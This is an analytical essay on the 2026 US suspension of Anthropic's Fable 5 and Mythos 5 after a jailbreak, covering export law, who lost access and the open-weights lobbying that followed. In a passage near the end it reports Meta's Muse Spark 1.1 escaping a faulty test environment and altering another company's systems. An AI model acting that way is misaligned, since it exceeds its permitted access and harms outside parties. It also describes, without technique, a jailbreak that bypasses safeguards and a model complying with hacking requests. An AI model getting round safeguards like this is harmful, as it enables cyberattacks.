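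Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told officials about it on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies also called the government. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

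The formal order arrived at 5.21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered transfers to the company's own foreign employees in California.

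### The government's reasons

Reporters who saw the letter described it differently. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, while Bloomberg reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both can be right, since he seems to have named a type of risk covered by the export regulations but not explained how these two models created it.

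Officials gave other reasons outside the letter. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Nolan also cites a report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The evidence was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion.

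It matters which of these was the real reason, because a company can patch a jailbreak in two weeks but can do little about the security of government networks. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

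The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. The government has often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese customers (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026), but this one covered all foreigners worldwide.

Lutnick cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The Export Control Reform Act lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Neither power helps unless giving someone access to a hosted model counts as exporting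 it. The government's argument needs three steps:

1. The model is technology under the export regulations.
2. A foreign person who uses the model receives that technology.
3. Releasing technology to a foreign person is an export, even inside the United States.

The third step is the ordinary rule on deemed exports, but the other two are new. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might be controlling: the weights, the model's answers and access to the model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees who handle them.

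The models' answers might sometimes count as technology under the regulations, which define it as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyber weapon could meet that definition, but a summary of a contract would not. To justify blocking all answers on this ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones.

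Access to a model is the hardest thing to classify as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. The Bureau explained in 2016 that a technology is not released just because someone could access it. The government could reply that people can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the deemed export rule excludes object code, even though a patient engineer can reverse-engineer the source code from it.

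The Bureau had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Even if remote access is an export, the regulation on military intelligence applies to a short list of countries, so it is a poor basis for cutting off Canada's access.

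On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter from Representative Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the Act's process for consulting other agencies and the public. Kessler later said that the kind of letter the department had used for the order did not require an interagency review. So an official can apparently cut off a general-purpose model without anyone outside the department having to consider what its legitimate users would lose.

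The courts had little time to settle any of this. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. The government withdrew it a week later, which gave the company most of what it wanted.

### Who lost access

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it. Legion, a company with employees in Canada, claimed that every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, according to TechSpot. But the model had been on sale for only three days, and Legion had a reason to overstate the harm because it was trying to win a lawsuit.

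Nobody seems to have measured what users lost. The loss was probably modest for most, because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available. A lawyer who went back to Claude Opus 4.8, for example, lost only the restricted model's advantage over it, and for less than three weeks. Security teams had more to lose, because the best model for finding flaws was one of the two that became unavailable.

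The order also threatened Anthropic's own research. Rozenshtein notes that it could have kept out some of the people needed to fix the jailbreak. However, it did not cover citizens or permanent residents, who include many foreign-born engineers. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) therefore overstates the effect when it argues that such a rule locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models because up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at the leading ones are foreign-born.

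The competitor Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the order as proof that customers could not rely on American models. Its shares rose 33 per cent according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, or roughly 100 per cent according to a letter from five senators published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). Both figures reflect what investors expected and do not measure what users lost. The order can have affected little more than the timing and advertising of a new open model from the city government of Rio de Janeiro, which Graylin and Rosenwasser also treat as a response to it. The model came out only two days after the shutdown, too soon to have been planned and built in response.

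### Was the capability available elsewhere?

Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak gave people nothing they could not get from other models. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested its claim, and three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same. If these results are right, the marginal risk of this jailbreak was close to zero.

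Within days, more than 120 security specialists and other technology professionals had signed an open letter supporting the company, PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported. They included Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer. *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* argues that a model must be able to recognise insecure code to write secure code, and that the order took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. The signatories were open to regulation but wanted rules based on scientific evaluation, with time for companies to fix problems.

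They also wrote that Anthropic's best models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic disagrees, and describes Mythos 5 as better at this than any other model and all but the most skilled people. So its objection concerned what this jailbreak had unlocked, whereas officials also worried about what the next one might unlock. An official told Axios that no other model on the market matched Mythos. Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked much more.

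### The case for the order

The best argument for the government's order is that any hole in Fable 5's safeguards deserved to be taken seriously if they were the only barrier between the public and the strongest hacking model in existence. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the export lawyer's version of this argument, which is to stop the export first and debate the technical merits later. Suspending a closed model preserves options because access can be restored. If the danger was real, eighteen days without Fable 5 was a minor loss.

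Officials also say they tried milder measures first. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access when asked. By 12 June, officials had heard that the jailbreak was harmless mainly from Anthropic, which was selling the model. Anthropic says it received no details of the threat. These accounts are hard to reconcile without a record of the calls.

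The argument for caution supports a short suspension better than it supports this order, which had no end date and no published conditions for lifting it. The legal theory also fit the danger poorly, because it covered only foreign persons. If a jailbreak could unlock a cyber weapon, an American criminal could use it too. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users.

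### How it ended

The government relented in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his warning that he could change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version the public used, stayed restricted.

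On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to the reporters Frenkel and Swanson, Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

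Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8, so programmers still bore a small part of the order's burden after it ended.

The export order has had some influence on later releases. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers may voluntarily show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not come forward.

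### What carries over to model weights

The order worked within hours because Anthropic held the only copies of the weights. If Anthropic had published them on 9 June, an order three days later would not have affected anyone who had already downloaded them. Hospitals and criminals would both have kept the model, so the order would have harmed legitimate users less and prevented much less misuse. The episode is therefore not evidence that a state can restrict published weights. It is more informative about a ban on publication, when the developer still holds the only copies, although such a ban would not interrupt anything people already use.

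The case supports the claim that a restriction on a general-purpose model affects all of its uses. The government was worried about hacking, but a company that makes software for lawyers ended up in court over the order. Nobody could have completely disabled the model's hacking ability without affecting its other abilities, which is the problem of separability.

Some of the damage had more to do with haste than with the models' many uses. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had never needed to know its customers' nationality. With a month's notice, it could perhaps have checked passports and company registrations, and most Americans would have kept their access. The number of users also mattered. Even a product with a single use would have caused an uproar if hundreds of millions of people had lost it on a Friday night. We therefore can't tell from the June order how much of the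 damage came from the models' many uses and how much from haste or the number of users.

The order exposes a weakness in estimates of what restrictions on open weights would cost. Those estimates assume that users who lose an open-weight model can switch to a closed one. In June a government removed two of the best closed models in an evening, and the five senators warned that customers would plan for a possible repeat. A downloaded model is useful insurance for a hospital or a foreign ministry, even if it is slightly worse, because nobody can switch it off. That insurance became more valuable after 12 June, which strengthened the case for open models in the dispute that followed in July.

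## Who opposes restrictions and whether they last

A restriction on a technology with many uses harms many people, but they won't necessarily get it lifted. Most of them will never write to a politician about model weights. The argument that wide use makes a restriction politically hard to keep therefore also has to assume that the people harmed are organised or that large companies share their interest. Without either, a restriction can last for decades, however much damage it does.

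### Why many losers can be weak

The economist Mancur Olson explained the difficulty in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign defeats a restriction, everybody who would have suffered from it benefits, including those who gave the campaign nothing. Each of them is therefore tempted to leave the work to others. A member of the group will pay for the whole campaign only if

s × p × V > K,

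where V is the group's total loss from the restriction, s is that member's share of it, p is how much the campaign raises the chance of victory, and K is what the campaign costs.

Suppose a ban on open weights would cause $1 billion in losses, and a $5 million campaign would raise the chance of defeating it by 10 percentage points. If a million people share the losses equally, the campaign is worth $100 to each of them and nobody pays for it. A cloud company that bore a tenth of the losses would expect to gain $10 million from the campaign, so it would pay for it alone, and everyone else would benefit for free.

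The many uses of AI model weights make users harder to organise against restrictions, because a hospital and a startup that reads builders' invoices don't belong to the same association. But they also tend to create suppliers with a lot at stake, since one chipmaker or cloud company can sell to both the hospital and the startup.

### The alliance against encryption controls

The campaign against encryption controls in the 1990s fits Olson's account fairly well. Tens of thousands of people signed an electronic petition against the Clipper chip, but the government kept promoting key escrow for several more years. Software companies had more influence. The Business Software Alliance, founded in 1988 to fight piracy, already had members, money and lobbyists when encryption became an issue. Olson thought large groups often get their lobbying this way, as a by-product of an organisation that exists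 for another purpose.

In 1998 companies and trade associations formed Americans for Computer Privacy, which also recruited civil-liberties and taxpayers' groups. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had cosponsored the bill that was heading for a vote when the government gave in.

Civil-liberties groups are harder to explain with Olson's theory, because their donors paid for a benefit that non-donors would share. The groups also did things that companies were reluctant to do. For example, the Electronic Frontier Foundation backed Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over his encryption program. A company that regularly needed export licences had good reason not to sue the department that issued them.

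The government could also divide its opponents. Banks were influential, but once they had their own exemption they had less reason to fight for anyone else's. After the government offered freer exports in return for developing key recovery, IBM and several other companies formed a group in 1996 to develop it. The limits that remained after the 2000 reform, on selling large network equipment to foreign governments, affected far fewer American companies.

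### Kimi K3 and the industry letter

The dispute of 2026 became urgent on 16 July, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day K3 became the first Chinese model to top a popular ranking for web-design code, displacing Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

In between, US officials were weighing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). They also considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against foreign developers that had "stolen" from American ones through distillation.

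There was a case for acting against Chinese models in particular. Just Security (2026) cites tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The article adds that Chinese models are displacing American open-weight developers.

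Startups would have been among those hurt most by a hosting ban, and they campaigned against it through the newly formed Little Tech Association. Larger companies joined them with an open letter on 24 July. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* lists Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell, IBM and Hugging Face among the first signatories, along with more than 20 others. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

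The letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), bases much of its case on the wide range of uses for AI. It argues that most tasks do not need a frontier model, and that America will win by getting AI into factories, hospitals, farms, classrooms and small businesses. It acknowledges that nobody can recall published weights, but says that prohibition is the wrong response. It asks the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". It also defends distillation as a normal technique and favors narrower legal remedies for unlawful copying.

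The signatories are mostly chipmakers, cloud providers, software companies and investors. No hospital, farm or school appears to be among them. The users the letter describes left their suppliers to speak for them, as Olson would predict.

### Anthropic's position and its critics

Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". According to Anthropic, a ban would address neither of his main fears: powerful models in the hands of authoritarian governments, and misuse by criminals and terrorists. The most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army, with weights that nobody publishes.

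Amodei asked for three other measures:

1. The government should stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
2. It should deter distillation on an industrial scale.
3. It should require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, while exempting weaker ones such as those from startups and universities.

On this view, people should test whether open models are more dangerous rather than assume the answer. Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He disagreed with it mainly over whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

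Critics thought these measures would amount to a ban. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) argues that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. He regards distillation as a form of learning, and finds it odd that an industry that trained its models on other people's work complains about theft. Anthropic paid authors a large settlement over a library of pirated books. Masnick also thinks restrictions would lead the next generation of software developers to build on foreign models.

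The criticism is overstated, since Amodei's proposals would still let developers publish a capable open model that passed its tests. But it is partly right. Amodei says distillation lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow, so an effective crackdown on it would leave people who rely on Chinese weights with worse models. The effect of mandatory testing would depend on the standard, and the critics would be right if no capable model could pass once users had removed its safeguards.

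### What each side sells

David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic sells access to closed models and has published no open-weight ones, so it would gain if cheap competitors disappeared. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but denied that this was the aim.

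Companies that profit from openly available weights have as much at stake as those that would gain from restrictions. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and cloud companies rent out the computers. Sharma describes how Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud service. Moonshot requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement under its Kimi K3 licence, and its revenue from selling access has reportedly tripled since the model's release.

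These interests do not explain everyone's position. Reflection AI and Arcee AI, American developers of open models, might have gained from a ban limited to their Chinese competitors, but both signed the letter. They may have feared that limits on Chinese models would spread to their own. OpenAI and Google mainly sell closed models, and they signed only after their absence made the news. Signing also committed them to little. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory tests before deployment, close to what Anthropic had proposed, so the two companies' positions on regulation were more alike than the list of signatories suggests.

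### The exemption and the bills

Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that in early August the US government exempted American open-weight models from its new safety review of frontier models. The review is supposed to be voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish the framework for it.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption of open-weight models partly to the campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, and reads it as covering Chinese models too. MacCarthy agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues that the campaign "overshot its mark". MacCarthy's example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got out of a faulty test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, and MacCarthy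 sees no reason to excuse that model from review just because more people will be able to run it.

Supporters of the exemption can answer that a review of safeguards is pointless if users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation. This is true but rather weak, because the company that hosts a closed model can often notice and intervene. A better reply is that evaluators can test a model with its safeguards removed, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. MacCarthy also argues that China would have more reason to cooperate on safety if foreign developers had to pass American tests to sell in the United States.

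In September, Congress advanced a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). That month, three senators, including the Republican majority leader, were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Stan reports that a company could challenge such a decision in federal court and that the bill would override state AI laws.

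By 4 December there were three more detailed proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous model |
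| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval first |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but would set no binding safety standards |

Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and most of it would take effect 18 months after it passed. All three proposals would affect developers of open weights more than other developers, because a regulator has reason to be stricter when it cannot reverse a mistaken approval once the weights are public.

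The industry is still lobbying. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, which had fought the encryption controls three decades earlier, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. It argued that the benefits, including lower costs, reach every sector of industry (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). But in hearings that week, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over the diversion of its chips to China, which he denied having known about. Nvidia is one of the campaign's leaders, and a coalition that depends on a few large companies can lose influence quickly when one of them does.

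### Countries that build on other people's models

Many of the people who would lose from an American or Chinese restriction live in neither country. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 other jurisdictions as of January 2026. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by someone who helped compile the CNAS count, reports that 50 of the projects were developing language models. Of the 40 that disclosed their method, 23 built at least partly on somebody else's open weights.

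Those 23 projects used 36 base models in total, since some used more than one. Nearly two-thirds of the models were American. Meta's Llama appeared 14 times, the French company Mistral's models 7 times, Google's Gemma 6 times and Alibaba's Qwen 5 times. Only one project used Qwen before 2025, but another was added in each quarter of that year. Chinese models were thus still a minority choice for governments, while American businesses were starting to favour them.

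A government that has downloaded a model can keep it forever, so it depends on developers only for new releases. Those releases are uncertain even without a ban, because Meta has kept some of its newer models closed and Alibaba has hinted that it may do the same. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would apply to some models deployed abroad, but not to access through apps and programming interfaces or to technology that is already public. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. CNAS describes the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights, and its *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* considers what this means for countries that want control over their own AI. Most existing uses would continue, so the effect of the controls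 will depend on how strictly officials treat new frontier models.

Foreign governments and other foreign users probably influence American policy mainly through the threat that they will switch to another supplier, which works only while another country is still publishing good models. After the June order against Anthropic, one former American official expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models at least "on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Lawfare notes that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free from the risk of export controls.

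### Breadth or competition with China

Rivalry with China could explain much of this even if the breadth of uses played no part. The letter, whose title is about American leadership, warns that restrictions would "drive innovation overseas". The exemption, as Hess describes it, favours American models. According to Sharma, every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. One of them, in the defence bill of December 2025, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. If Congress had been concerned mainly for users, it would have had little reason to treat models differently by country of origin.

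Competition with China has become an argument for publishing weights partly because the weights have many uses. Winning foreign users is worthwhile when a technology has many civilian uses and people build other products on it. The United States also competes with China in weapons, but nobody proposes publishing American warhead designs so that other countries will adopt them.

Advanced chips are a problem for this explanation. They have nearly as many uses as the models that run on them, and Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world, yet the United States has restricted their sale to China for years. One difference is that chip controls leave American customers free to buy chips, so Nvidia has few allies among them, whereas a hosting ban would directly affect American startups and cloud companies. Another is that chips are physical goods and easier to control. There are too few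 cases to tell how much each difference matters.

The evidence from 2026 is also only a few months old. In early September, officials were still considering the measures against Chinese models that the July letter opposed. The campaign may have delayed them, or the government itself may have doubted that the measures would work.

### What a serious incident could change

The people a restriction protects are even harder to organise than the people it burdens, because nobody knows in advance who the victims of an attack will be. Most voters would also share the benefits of safety whether or not they lobbied for it, so they can leave the lobbying to others. Some supporters of tighter control have still organised. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development.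 Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories.

A disaster would change this by giving the danger identifiable victims. Even the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which nobody died, led to a bill in Congress, presented on 23 July, that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The industry letter came out the next day. The break-in did not prevent the campaign for open weights, perhaps because the models responsible were closed and an open model had helped with the investigation.

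The attacks of September 2001 did not bring back controls on encryption, although a senator tried to restore them. This precedent offers supporters of open weights only limited reassurance, because a model can help attackers carry out an attack as well as conceal it. However many hospitals and startups used open-weight models, they would find it much harder to defend their access if investigators traced an epidemic to one.

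Harm from a Chinese model would probably revive the proposal for a hosting ban, while harm from an American model would threaten the exemption from federal review. But investigators might not be able to identify the model, because the attacker could have run it on a private machine, leaving the developer with no record. Legislators under pressure to act would then have little reason to limit a new rule to one model or country.
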